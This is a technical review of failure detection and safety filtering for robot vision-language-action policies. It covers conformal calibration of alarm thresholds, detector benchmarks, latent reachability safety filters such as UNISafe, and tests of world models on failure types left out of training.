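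Seligmann and colleagues tested this on six real tasks with two VLAs. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of alarms are correct as the detector catches more failures. The combined detector scores between 0.86 and 1.00 with the policy X-VLA, and between 0.63 and 0.96 with π0.5. These numbers can't be compared with AUROC scores, because they depend on how often the policy fails.

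The combined score beats both of its parts in only 3 of the 12 pairings of task and policy. In the kitchen task with π0.5, the plan-inconsistency score alone reaches 0.99, while the combination reaches only 0.74 because the feature score is poor. But an engineer with no failures to test on can't know which score to drop, so the combination is still a sensible default.

Seligmann and colleagues measure timing by how much of the episode has passed at the first alarm. They count a missed failure as a full episode and summarise the result over different levels of precision. On a stacking task with π0.5, both scores reach 0.95 on the precision-recall measure, but the feature score has slightly better timing (0.10 against 0.12, where lower is better). It needs no smoothing, so it can react sooner. The whole detector adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds per chunk.

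Neither score will detect the failure of a policy that acts confidently in a familiar scene. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a robot that confidently stops and one that ignores its instruction. If a robot is told to put a cup on the shelf but smoothly puts it on the table, as it did in many demonstrations, both its features and its plans may look normal.

### Setting the threshold with 19 successful runs

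All four detectors set their thresholds with some form of conformal prediction. In the simplest form, an engineer collects 19 successful robot runs that were not used for training. The threshold is the highest risk score reached in any of these runs. A later run triggers an alarm only if its score goes above this threshold.

If an alarm is raised only when a run scores higher than all 19 earlier successful runs, the chance of a false alarm on the next successful run is at most 5%. This requires the 20 runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Each run then has the same chance of having the highest score, so the new run exceeds the other 19 with a probability of at most 1 in 20. The limit holds regardless of how the scores are distributed or how good the detector is.

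For $n$ calibration runs and a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the general rule sets the threshold at the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

With $n = 19$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 19, which selects the largest score. With 18 successful runs, $k$ would still be 19 but there would be only 18 scores, so 18 runs are too few for a 5% target. The lowest target that the 7 calibration runs in the cable experiment can support is 12.5%, just below the 15% that Ward and colleagues chose.

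The 5% is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. An unlucky engineer may get 19 unusually low scores, which would set the threshold too low. If the runs are independent, there is about a 14% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%. More calibration runs make this less likely.

The calculation doesn't involve failures, so it can't limit how many the detector misses. A detector that gave each run a random score would meet the 5% target for false alarms but catch only about 5% of failures. A detector that scored failed runs lower than successful ones might catch none. Engineers have to test a detector on failures to find out how many it misses, even if it needed none in training.

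The guarantee also no longer holds when the task or robot changes. Suppose the highest score among 19 successful cup runs is 0.6. If successful runs at a drawer usually reach 0.7, because the images are less familiar, most of those runs will trigger the alarm. In tests of SAFE on tasks not used for calibration, false alarms exceeded the target on three of five benchmarks. A new policy, a moved camera or a worn gripper can also push false alarms above the target.

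Foresight and SAFE use a version called functional conformal prediction, in which the threshold changes during the run:

$$\delta_t = m_t + q\,d_t.$$

Here $m_t$ is the average score of successful calibration runs at time $t$, and $d_t$ measures how much those scores vary. The constant $q$ comes from each run's largest deviation above the average, in units of $d_t$. A changing threshold is useful if scores normally rise during a task, as they must in SAFE's MLP version. It can be awkward if task length varies a lot, so Seligmann and colleagues keep their thresholds constant.

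### Five detectors on the same rollouts

The four detectors' published results mostly come from different robots, tasks and measures, so they don't show which detector is best. However, Zhang and colleagues ran Foresight, SAFE and three detectors trained only on successes (Gauge, FAIL-Detect and RND) on the same simulated rollouts. Gauge uses latents from a video world model, while the adapted versions of FAIL-Detect and RND use the VLA's internal features. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged (0.5 is chance).

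| Detector | Trained on failures | LIBERO-Long | ManiSkill-Long | BEHAVIOR-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | No | 0.90 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.50 | 0.54 / 0.52 |
| RND | No | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.83 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
| Gauge | No | 0.88 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
| SAFE, LSTM | Yes | 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.64 |
| Foresight, Transformer | Yes | 0.89 / 0.94 | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.76 / 0.78 |

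Training on failures gives no clear advantage in AUROC on the two benchmarks with shorter tasks, where RND nearly matches or slightly beats Foresight. On BEHAVIOR-1K, both detectors trained on failures are clearly ahead. This fits the idea that unusual moments are common in long household tasks and that examples of failure help show which ones matter. But the detectors also differ in their inputs and networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on failures.

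BEHAVIOR-1K is also the most informative of the three, because it has 50 successes and 50 failures for each task. On LIBERO-Long, the policy's success rate ranges from 2% on one task to 100% on another. A detector that scored each rollout only by its task's failure rate, without using anything the robot did, would reach an AUROC of about 0.86 there. The five detectors reach 0.88 to 0.91, which is barely better. Scoring by failure rate alone would give about 0.67 on ManiSkill-Long and only 0.5 on BEHAVIOR-1K.

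The length of a rollout can also reveal its outcome. Gu and colleagues point out that the LIBERO simulator stops when the robot succeeds, while failed rollouts run to the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps could separate the two perfectly. In their own tests, they cut all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest one before scoring. Zhang and colleagues describe no such correction.

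It's less clear that a world model gives better features than the policy itself. When both methods use an LSTM, Foresight's AUROC is 0.86, 0.76 and 0.75 on the three benchmarks, and SAFE's is 0.91, 0.82 and 0.72. The policy's features score higher on two of the three, so part of Foresight's lead on ManiSkill-Long and BEHAVIOR-1K seems to come from the Transformer. The MLP version of SAFE is a poor basis for comparison because it scores 0.52 on LIBERO-Long here but 0.90 in Gu and colleagues' own test with the same policy and tasks. The rerun probably had a problem.

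The balanced accuracies are probably somewhat too high for all five detectors, because Zhang and colleagues tried 15 false-alarm targets for each one and reported the target with the best balanced accuracy across the test folds. Foresight's best target on LIBERO-Long was 2%, but the calibration sets there contain only about 25 successful rollouts, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 4%. The predictor had also trained on the calibration rollouts but not on the test rollouts, so the two sets are not fully exchangeable.

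On real robots, Foresight has the highest AUROC in three of four settings, with scores between 0.87 and 0.93. Its lead is only 0.01 on the Franka arm, which was tested with 44 rollouts. In the fourth setting, which uses the policy SmolVLA on a smaller arm, RND trained on no failures and scores 0.82, compared with 0.79 for Foresight.

### When most alarms are false

Test sets usually contain a much higher share of failures than a working robot produces, which makes alarms look more reliable than they will be in use. The next table illustrates this with a hypothetical detector that catches 70% of failures and has a 10% false-positive rate. Only the robot's failure rate varies.

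| Failures in 1,000 runs | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 50 | 88% |
| 200 | 140 | 80 | 64% |
| 50 | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| 30 | 21 | 97 | 18% |

The top row has the same share of failures as the BEHAVIOR-1K rollouts. The bottom row is close to the failure rate of the released Cosmos Policy on LIBERO-Goal, which failed about once in 34 episodes. AUROC and balanced accuracy would be the same in every row, so an operator can't use either one alone to estimate how many alarms to expect or how many of them will be correct.

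If a higher threshold cut the false-positive rate to 1% and the share of failures caught to 40%, the detector would raise 20 correct alarms and about 10 false ones on the robot with 50 failures. But it would miss 30 failures instead of 15. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on what happens after an alarm. If the robot only pauses and looks at the cup again, 95 false alarms may take a few minutes in total. If each one calls a technician across the building, people will probably start ignoring them.

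## Avoiding a predicted failure

A correct alarm is of little use if the robot can no longer prevent the failure. Suppose a robot grips an open bag of sweets near the bottom and yanks it upwards. When the bag starts to tip, every sweet is still inside, so a spill detector would not raise an alarm. But it is already too late to keep the sweets in by slowing down or turning the bag.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use this example to distinguish states that look like failures from states in which failure has become unavoidable. They call the second kind doomed and build a safety filter, a module that overrides the policy before the robot enters a doomed state.

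A simple simulated driving task shows how early a warning must come to prevent a failure. A car drives at a constant 1 metre per second and can turn by at most 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres. It must miss a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres. If the car is heading straight for the centre, it can still turn away at 0.6 metres from the obstacle's edge, but below about 0.52 metres it will crash whatever it does. Even a correct warning in the last half-second before impact therefore comes too late to prevent the crash.

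### The safety value

The filter uses reachability analysis, a method from control theory for working out which states a system can still avoid. It starts with a function $\ell(s)$ that is positive if state $s$ is acceptable and negative if it is a failure. The safety value $V(s)$ is the lowest $\ell$ that the robot will encounter from now on if it always takes the best available action:

$$V(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\; \max_{a} V(f(s,a))\right\}$$

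Here $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$. The maximum selects the safest action, and the minimum preserves the value at the worst moment, so a later recovery can't cancel out a spill. If $V(s)$ is negative, every choice of actions leads to failure.

The bag of sweets has three states in a simplified version.

| State | $\ell$ | What can follow | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag level | 1 | Level, if the robot lifts slowly; tipping, if it yanks | 1 |
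| Bag tipping | 1 | Spilled, whatever the robot does | −1 |
| Sweets spilled | −1 | Spilled | −1 |

The spilled state has a value of −1. The tipping bag and the level bag both have $\ell = 1$, but the tipping bag's only successor has a value of −1, so its own value is $\min\{1, -1\} = -1$. The level bag can stay level, so the maximum over its two actions is 1 and its value is 1.

The simplest filter lets the policy act while the current state's value is positive and otherwise switches to a fallback policy, which takes the action with the highest value. In this example, the filter switches one step too late, because the value drops only once the bag is tipping. A safer rule checks the value of the state that would follow the policy's proposed action. The yank would lead to a state with a value of −1, so the filter replaces it with a slow lift while the bag is still level. On a real robot with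 short time steps, the value usually falls more gradually, and a small safety margin gives the fallback policy more time to act.

Engineers can write down $f$ for a car, but they can hardly do so for a bag of loose sweets. Nakamura and colleagues replace $f$ with a latent world model trained on successes, random movements and failures. A classifier trained on images labelled safe or failed provides $\ell$. People need to label only visible failures, because the recursion identifies the earlier states from which failure is unavoidable.

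Computing $V$ exactly is impossible when a state has hundreds of numbers (544 in the car task), so a neural network learns to approximate it by reinforcement learning inside the world model. The robot doesn't have to spill more sweets for this part of the training. The learned value follows a slightly different equation, in which $z$ is the latent state, $z'$ is the predicted next one and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1:

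$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a} V(z')\right\}$$

The original equation can have more than one solution. For the level bag, any value between −1 and 1 satisfies it, because the bag can stay level forever. The new equation has only one solution, but $\gamma$ limits how far ahead the filter can detect an unavoidable spill. If $\ell$ is 1 until the spill and −1 after it, a state $n$ steps before an unavoidable spill has a value of $1 - 2\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is −0.06 at six steps but +0.04 at seven, so the filter would classify the bag as safe at seven steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value stays negative up to 68 steps ahead.

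### A car, some blocks and a bag of sweets

The car task allows a direct check because conventional numerical methods can compute which states are truly doomed. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on camera images and the car's heading from 2,000 drives with random steering. Each imagined drive started from a real image and lasted only 25 steps, to keep the predictions from drifting. The learned value separated safe from doomed states with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy, at most 1) of 0.984, close to that of a filter that was given the car's exact position and equations of motion.

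In a second simulated task, a robot arm may touch, push and tilt blocks but must not topple them. In one example, the value indicates at step 14 that toppling is unavoidable, while the failure becomes visible only at step 28. The robot left fewer attempts unfinished with the filter than with policies trained with a penalty for failures or a limit on how often failures may occur.

The real-world test used a Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles. When the arm followed a weak policy trained on demonstrations, it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Even with so few attempts, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The filter didn't hinder a stronger policy. A person controlling the arm remotely could also grasp, move and pull the bag freely, while the filter corrected movements that would have caused a spill.

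The filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with different backgrounds, but it failed on bags of M&M's. Nakamura and colleagues caution that even a perfectly computed value gives assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. If the world model wrongly predicts that a yanked bag will stay level, the filter will allow the yank.

### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

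Reachability analysis can make the effect of a world model's overly optimistic predictions worse. Since it takes the maximum over all actions, a single action wrongly predicted to end safely is enough to make a state look safe when failure is unavoidable. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows an extreme case. Its world model had never trained on a car entering one of two forbidden regions. When the model predicted such a drive, the predicted car jumped out of the region and reappeared somewhere safe.

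Their method, UNISafe, adds the model's epistemic uncertainty as a second reason to intervene. An ensemble of $K$ small networks predicts the next latent state, and the uncertainty $u$ measures how much their predictions disagree:

$$u = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability distribution predicted by network $k$, and $H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Suppose two networks predict whether a block will fall. If both give a 50% chance of a fall, they agree that the outcome is random. Their average is as uncertain as each prediction, so $u$ is zero. If one gives a 100% chance and the other 0%, the average is again 50%, but neither prediction is uncertain on its own, so $u$ is high. Such disagreement suggests that the training data contain little information about the case.

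Seo and colleagues then count a prediction as a failure if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. The new version of $\ell$ is

$$\tilde{\ell} = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. It is negative if the state looks like a failure or if the model doesn't know what will happen. The rest of the calculation stays the same, so the filter also avoids states from which the robot can't get back to familiar ground.

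The threshold comes from a form of conformal prediction that works on whole trajectories, because successive steps of one attempt aren't independent. For each calibration trajectory, the method takes a high quantile of $u$, such as the level that 95% of the steps stay below. It then sets $\epsilon$ so that a chosen share of new trajectories, such as 95%, will have a quantile below it. With these settings, a familiar 100-step attempt has at least a 95% chance of no more than five steps above the threshold, though each of those steps could trigger an intervention. Like the alarm thresholds described earlier, $\epsilon$ limits only false alarms in familiar conditions, not missed dangers.

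### UNISafe with limited data

Seo and colleagues first tested whether uncertainty alone can reveal a failure missing from the data. They trained on 1,000 drives in which the simulated car never entered the forbidden region. With the calibrated threshold, the value correctly identified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states identified to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 cut the share of safe states identified to 85%. A threshold slightly too loose can therefore do much more harm than one slightly too strict.

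In another version of the car task, the training data had 1,000 safe drives and only 50 random ones that might include crashes. UNISafe classified states more accurately than the earlier filter and kept the car safe more often across 181 difficult starting positions.

In the second task, a simulated Franka arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three, and the top block has to land on the bottom one. The 3,000 training trajectories came from the policy itself and included failures. The table gives the results from 1,000 random starting conditions.

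| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Unfamiliarity only, trained on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 13.5% |
| UNISafe (known failures and unfamiliarity) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| Same, without separating out randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

The filter trained only on successes does slightly better than the one that uses failure data but ignores uncertainty. UNISafe, which combines the two approaches, reduces failures further. Compared with the success-only filter, it has 8 fewer failures per 100 attempts, but 7 more unfinished attempts and only one more success. On this task, training on failures mainly helped the robot avoid damage rather than succeed more often.

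The third task was Jenga with a real Franka arm. The training data contained 150 random trajectories without contact, 480 successes and 90 failures, which can't cover every way a tower may fall. With UNISafe running, a person controlling the arm could still tilt and pull blocks, but the filter intervened when a movement threatened the tower. Seo and colleagues also replayed the actions from 50 attempts that had ended in collapse, and the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the earlier filter. Because the test used only dangerous actions, it can't measure how often UNISafe interrupts a harmless movement.

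### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

UNISafe shares a weakness with the cable-handling detector described earlier, whose uncertainty rose when only the colour of a block changed. A robot that has only seen red cups may be uncertain about a blue one, even though the new colour is no reason to stop the robot.

The argument for intervening anyway is that the model's safety estimate can't be trusted in unfamiliar situations. In the blue cup example, the filter has no good grounds for classifying the movement as either dangerous or safe. Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on how much it disrupts the task. In the block task, UNISafe overrode the policy in 37.7% of steps, more than five times as often as the filter for known failures. Many of these interventions were probably needless, because the policy succeeded in 58% of attempts with no filter, but the published figures don't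 show how many.

Over whole attempts, UNISafe prevents about 10 more failures per 100 than the filter for known failures, but leaves 7 more attempts unfinished. That's a good trade even if a failure is no worse than a timeout. Compared with UNISafe, the last filter in the table prevents another 2 failures but leaves another 20 attempts unfinished, so it makes sense only if a failure is more than ten times as bad as a timeout. That might be reasonable for a robot carrying a glass, but a robot stacking wooden blocks could try again after a failure.

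Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the world model may be wrong even in familiar situations, where its networks agree. In that case, the filter gets no signal to intervene. They also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that there are no visual distractions. If the lighting changes and every prediction becomes uncertain, the fallback policy has no familiar state to steer towards.

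### Avoiding failures through policy training

A safety filter needs the world model to run alongside the policy. In WorldGuide's third training stage, Liu and colleagues instead use the world model to teach the policy and then remove it. By this point, the first two stages have trained the model to predict failures and to separate them from similar successes. Liu and colleagues freeze the world model, feed it the policy's proposed actions $\hat{a}$ and compare the predicted future with frames from a successful demonstration. The reward is the negative distance between them:

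$$r = -d\big(g(\phi(s), \hat{a}),\; \phi(s_{\text{success}})\big)$$

As before, $\phi$ encodes images and $g$ predicts future latents. The policy minimises the average of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} - 0.1\,r$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}$ is the usual loss for imitating demonstrations and $r$ is the reward. Because the world model is a neural network, training can calculate how a small change to each action would change the reward. If the gripper is about to close a centimetre to the left of the cup, this calculation can show that it should move right. Reinforcement learning from a single success or failure label would have to find this correction by trial and error.

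The table sets WorldGuide's success rates, given earlier, beside those of another VLA. RoboTwin here means 12 tasks without added visual variation.

| Benchmark | Other VLA | WorldGuide |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 97.2% (VLA-JEPA) | 98.4% |
| RoboTwin | 81.6% (GR00T-N1.5) | 85.7% |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | 65.2% (VLA-JEPA) | 72.0% |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX | 57.3% (VLA-JEPA) | 64.8% |

The other VLAs differ in more than their use of failures, so the earlier stage-by-stage comparison with the base policy is more informative. In that comparison, training on failures and then separating them from successes accounts for about 40% (WidowX) to 75% (Google robot) of the total improvement.

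Liu and colleagues also tried other rewards on RoboTwin. With one based on the prediction error of a world model trained only on successes, the policy reached 82.5%, which is 2.4 percentage points better than the base policy, even though this type of reward barely distinguished successes from failures (AUROC near 0.5). The reward used in WorldGuide has an AUROC of 0.85 and adds another 3.2 points. Better recognition of failures thus seems to help, but some of the benefit comes from predicting the future at all.

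The evidence from a real ARX LIFT2 robot is thin. WorldGuide succeeded in 11 of 60 attempts at three precise placement tasks, while the policies π0 and π0.5 each succeeded in 7. The extra successes came with a square and a triangle, which have to be turned the right way. With a circle, WorldGuide did no better than π0. Four extra successes in 60 attempts could easily be chance, though the pattern fits the idea that WorldGuide learned to avoid small errors of position and angle.

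Discarding the world model makes the finished policy fast. It takes 225 milliseconds to produce a chunk of actions, compared with 1,413 for Cosmos Policy and 4,482 for LingBot-VA, which both reach 98.5% on LIBERO. But nothing then checks the actions while the robot is working. In the real-world tests, all three policies often repeated the same unsuccessful movement after an initial error.

### Better predictions, worse control

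Xu and colleagues found that training Cosmos Policy on replayed grasps made it worse at opening a drawer in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. They added 513 counterfactual replays of grasping, 262 of them failures, to 1,291 official recordings. They tested the policy on opening a drawer and closing a double door, neither of which appeared in those replays. In some runs, they also added drawer and door replays. The AUROC column shows how well the values identified failures in other drawer and door rollouts.

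| Replays added | Steps | AUROC | Value gap | Drawer opened | Door closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | – | 0.634 | 0.017 | 28/30 | 30/30 |
| Grasping | 5,000 | 0.674 | 0.067 | 17/30 | 23/30 |
| Grasping | 20,000 | 0.677 | 0.034 | 26/30 | 29/30 |
| Grasping, failed actions masked | 5,000 | 0.662 | 0.031 | 20/30 | 30/30 |
| Grasping, drawers and doors | 5,000 | 0.839 | 0.030 | 25/30 | 26/30 |
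| Grasping, drawers and doors | 20,000 | 0.780 | 0.019 | 25/30 | 28/30 |

The model with the largest value gap is the worst at both tasks. The gap shows that its values respond more strongly to changes in the actions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because nobody executed the altered actions used to measure it. Detection of real failures hardly improved. The model that detects failures best, with an AUROC of 0.839, controls the robot better than the model with the largest gap, but no better than the released model.

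Imitating failed actions probably caused some of the drop in success. When Xu and colleagues masked the action loss on failed replays, success at closing the door returned to 30 of 30. Success with the drawer rose only from 17 to 20, so something else must have contributed. The network may have lost some of its ability to handle drawers while it trained on grasps. Longer training restored most of the lost performance but also halved the value gap.

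It's also possible that further training of any kind would have reduced control. The RoboCasa results don't include the success rate of a model trained for just as long on official data alone, but the LIBERO results do. There, the released model succeeded in 98.65% of episodes on average. More training on official data lowered this to 96.80%, and training that included counterfactual replays lowered it to 96.55%. Nearly all of this loss therefore came with the extra training rather than the added failures.

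Another way to use better predictions is to have the policy propose several actions and execute the one with the highest predicted value. This leaves the policy unchanged. Xu and colleagues found no statistically established benefit from it, but a real benefit could be hard to detect when the policy is already good. Suppose a policy succeeds in 28 of 30 episodes, and the model ranks a good proposal above a bad one 67% of the time. If one choice between two independent proposals decided each episode, selection would raise the success rate from 93.3% to about 95.5%, which is less than one extra success in 30 episodes. With the same model, a policy that succeeds half the time would improve from 50% to 58.5%.

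## Testing on failure types left out of training

Most of the tests described so far used the same failure types as training. An engineer who trains a world model on missed grasps and tilted wrists will also want to know whether it can predict a dropped cup. The direct test is to leave one failure type out of training and measure how well the model predicts it.

### Designing an excluded-type test

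Suppose an engineer has recordings of six failure types. To test on early releases, the engineer removes every early release from the training data, including the harmless ones, and trains on the other five types. The engineer keeps the robot, tasks and cameras the same in training and testing, because a change in any of them could also cause a poor result.

The result is hard to interpret without two other models. One is trained without any added failures, to show how well the model already predicts early releases. The other is trained on all six types, to show how much actual examples of early releases help. Suppose the model wrongly predicts success for 80% of early releases with no added failures, 50% after training on the other five types, and 30% after training on all six. The other five types then account for 30 of the 50 points of improvement. If training on all six types doesn't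 help either, the test can't measure transfer, because there is no improvement to compare against.

All three models should train for the same number of steps on the same number of recordings. Each model should also be trained several times, because Xu and colleagues found optimism between 30% and 43% across four runs of nearly the same recipe.

The test set should include early releases that do no harm, such as one where the cup is already almost on the table. Without them, the test can't measure false alarms. Measuring optimism alone isn't enough, because lowering all of a model's values also reduces it.

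The engineer also has to set the alarm threshold without using the excluded type, since nobody can calibrate on a failure that hasn't happened yet. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies the same rule to tasks when it tests failure detectors for VLAs. It tunes and calibrates the detectors only on training tasks, tests them on new tasks, and averages the results over three random splits. On LIBERO, each split has seven training tasks and three test tasks. The same procedure would work with failure types instead of tasks, ideally leaving out each type in turn.

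### How an excluded type can leak back in

Removing one failure label from the training data doesn't always remove every example that resembles that failure. For example, a gripper can drop a cup because it held the cup too weakly or because it opened too soon. In both cases the fingers stop supporting the cup, and the images may look almost the same, so a model trained on weak grips has already seen something close to an early release. Labels also may not identify the cause of a failure. Zhang and colleagues note that the failure labels in WorldFailBench describe visible behaviour without establishing what went wrong inside the policy. A stricter test would group failures by what happens to the object and leave the whole group out of training.

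Older training data may also contain the excluded failure type. Xu and colleagues, for example, exclude a type of altered replay but keep the 300 failed rollouts in Cosmos Policy's official data. If some of those rollouts show a robot dropping something, the model still trains on drops even when the altered replays of drops are excluded.

Counterfactual replay creates another leak between training and test data because it produces many recordings from one demonstration. If an engineer holds out an early release but trains the model on a weak grip from the same demonstration, the model has already trained on a failure with the same cup in the same position. It could then give the early release a low value because the scene is familiar. Keeping all recordings from a demonstration on the same side of the split prevents this.

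Some evidence suggests that a scene's familiarity affects the model's optimism. Of the 484 failures in Xu and colleagues' main test, 53 come from three demonstrations that aren't in the official data. The released model's optimism is 26% on those 53 failures, compared with 79% on the full set. Three demonstrations are too few to show that familiarity causes optimism, because they also differ in task and failure type. But the gap is large enough that a test should control for familiarity.

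Finally, a model may learn to recognise how the failures were made. In an altered replay, the commands suddenly depart from a smooth demonstration, and a model could treat any such departure as a failure. *FailBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models that judge robot attempts, warns that a model can detect artificial failures partly by recognising how the data was generated. The benchmark combines 2,197 attempts from fourteen public sources. Five detectors fine-tuned on robot failures can be compared directly with their base models, and all five do worse. This result concerns judging recorded attempts rather than predicting them, and the sources differ in much more than failure type. Still, it's a good reason not to test only on failures made by the same program as the training data.

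### CureWM with one type removed

Xu and colleagues used LIBERO-Goal to test CureWM, their counterfactual replay method, on failure types left out of training. They removed all replays with one type of alteration, trained two models on the remaining data and tested them on the removed failures. They did this for five of their six types. The table gives optimism, where lower is better, for two groups of test failures.

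| Type left out | Group | Failures | Released model | New model 1 | New model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak grip | A | 31 | 80.6% | 45.2% | 19.4% |
| Weak grip | B | 25 | 60.0% | 24.0% | 40.0% |
| Premature release | A | 36 | 88.9% | 41.7% | 55.6% |
| Premature release | B | 31 | 51.6% | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| Contact oscillation | A | 13 | 92.3% | 53.8% | 69.2% |
| Contact oscillation | B | 19 | 57.9% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
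| Wrist tilt | A | 24 | 83.3% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Wrist tilt | B | 33 | 57.6% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Carry slip | A | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Carry slip | B | 6 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The two new models wrongly predicted success much less often than the released model on weak grips and premature releases. With both groups combined, the released model predicted success for 40 of the 56 failed weak grips, and the new models did so for 20 and 16. For premature releases, the released model predicted success for 48 of 67, and the new models did so for 22 and 27.

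Training on the other five failure types did not improve predictions for wrist tilts overall. The released model predicted success for 39 of 57 failed tilts, and both new models did so for 41. The share of failures predicted as successes fell slightly in group A but rose from 57.6% to 69.7% in group B. The model can, however, learn about tilts from examples. In a separate set of 49 failed tilts, a model fine-tuned only on official data predicted success for 46, while one also trained on altered replays, including tilts, did so for 12.

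The groups are small, so the percentages are uncertain. For premature releases in group A, the first new model made 15 optimistic predictions on 36 failures. A common 95% interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With $\hat p = 15/36$, $n = 36$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 58%. The released model's 89% is well above this range, so the improvement in this group is unlikely to be chance. The rise for wrist tilts in group B could easily be chance, because the interval for 23 of 33 runs from about 53% to 83% and includes the original 57.6%.

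These intervals are too narrow because they treat every failure as independent. All 67 failed premature releases came from at most 27 demonstrations, an average of at least about 2.5 per demonstration that produced any. If a model is wrong about a cup released slightly early, it's probably also wrong about the same cup released a little earlier. If each demonstration supplies three failures and the correlation between their results is 0.5, the 36 failures carry as much information as 18 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 22% and 64%. Narrowing it to about 10 percentage points either side would require nearly 100 independent failures.

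A larger problem is that, for the excluded types, the test reports only optimism, not AUROC, value gap or false-positive rate. The new models may have learned that a weak grip drops the cup, or they may give low values to most altered actions, harmful or not. Training on replays doesn't lower the value of every altered action, since the models trained without wrist tilts still gave high values to most failed tilts. But the new models may have learned to give low values to any unusual gripper command.

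Xu and colleagues could run a better check with data they already have. Their main test set includes weak grips (122 failed, 158 successful) and premature releases (140 failed, 140 successful), none of which come from the demonstrations used to make the training replays. They could use these recordings to test the models trained with a failure type left out. This would measure both missed failures and false alarms, and would reduce the problem of shared demonstrations.

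The model may still have a shortcut if training and testing use the same tasks. In the main test set, weak grips caused 40 or 41 failures in 56 attempts at each of the three highest severities. The number hardly changes with severity, probably because some LIBERO-Goal tasks, such as pushing a plate, don't need a firm grip. A model could learn from premature releases which tasks fail when the gripper opens, then predict that the same tasks will fail with a weak grip. This would help it predict failures on these tasks, but wouldn't show that it can predict how a weak grip affects a new object.

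### Types in training that the model didn't learn

A model can score poorly on an excluded failure type just because that type is hard to learn. Training on examples of contact oscillation left AUROC at about 0.5. Even at the highest severity, where 30 of 56 attempts failed, AUROC was 0.38 for the released model and 0.39 after training. With contact oscillation left out, optimism fell in group A and stayed the same in group B. The unchanged result in group B can't be attributed to leaving the type out, because including it didn't help the model detect these failures either.

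The released model already detected approach overshoot well, and Xu and colleagues didn't run the excluded-type test on it. This leaves weak grips, premature releases and wrist tilts as the only types that the model clearly learned when its training included examples of them, and that the test also excluded from training.

Even for these types, the improvement depends heavily on severity. The table shows AUROC among attempts with the same alteration at the same severity, before and after training on replays of all six types.

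| Alteration | Severity | Failures in 56 attempts | Released model | With replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak grip | 0.6 | 40 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Weak grip | 1.0 | 40 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Premature release | 0.6 | 39 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Premature release | 1.0 | 40 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Wrist tilt | 0.6 | 23 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Wrist tilt | 1.0 | 35 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

At a severity of 0.6, weak grips caused as many failures as at 1.0, but the model was much worse at identifying them. It seems to need a large change in the commands before it lowers its value enough. The model can therefore miss a moderately weak grip even though it was trained on weak grips. Results for excluded failure types should also be broken down by severity, because an average could hide that only the most obvious errors transfer.

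### Leaving out parts of WorldReforge's data

Zhao and colleagues provide better-matched comparisons, though they measure something different. They trained Cosmos3 Nano on four mixtures of altered grasps. One mixture included changes to position, rotation and closing time, and each of the others left out one of these types. Every mixture had 768 segments, so those that left out a type had more segments of the remaining two. Each model trained for 400 steps.

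The table gives position errors, in pixels, on 200 clips of the type left out.

| Type left out | Object error, released model | Object error, trained on all three | Object error, type left out | Gripper error, trained on all three | Gripper error, type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 7.24 | 5.58 | 5.39 | 2.54 | 2.88 |
| Rotation | 8.15 | 7.03 | 7.03 | 2.66 | 2.81 |
| Closing time | 7.19 | 5.78 | 5.61 | 3.00 | 3.25 |

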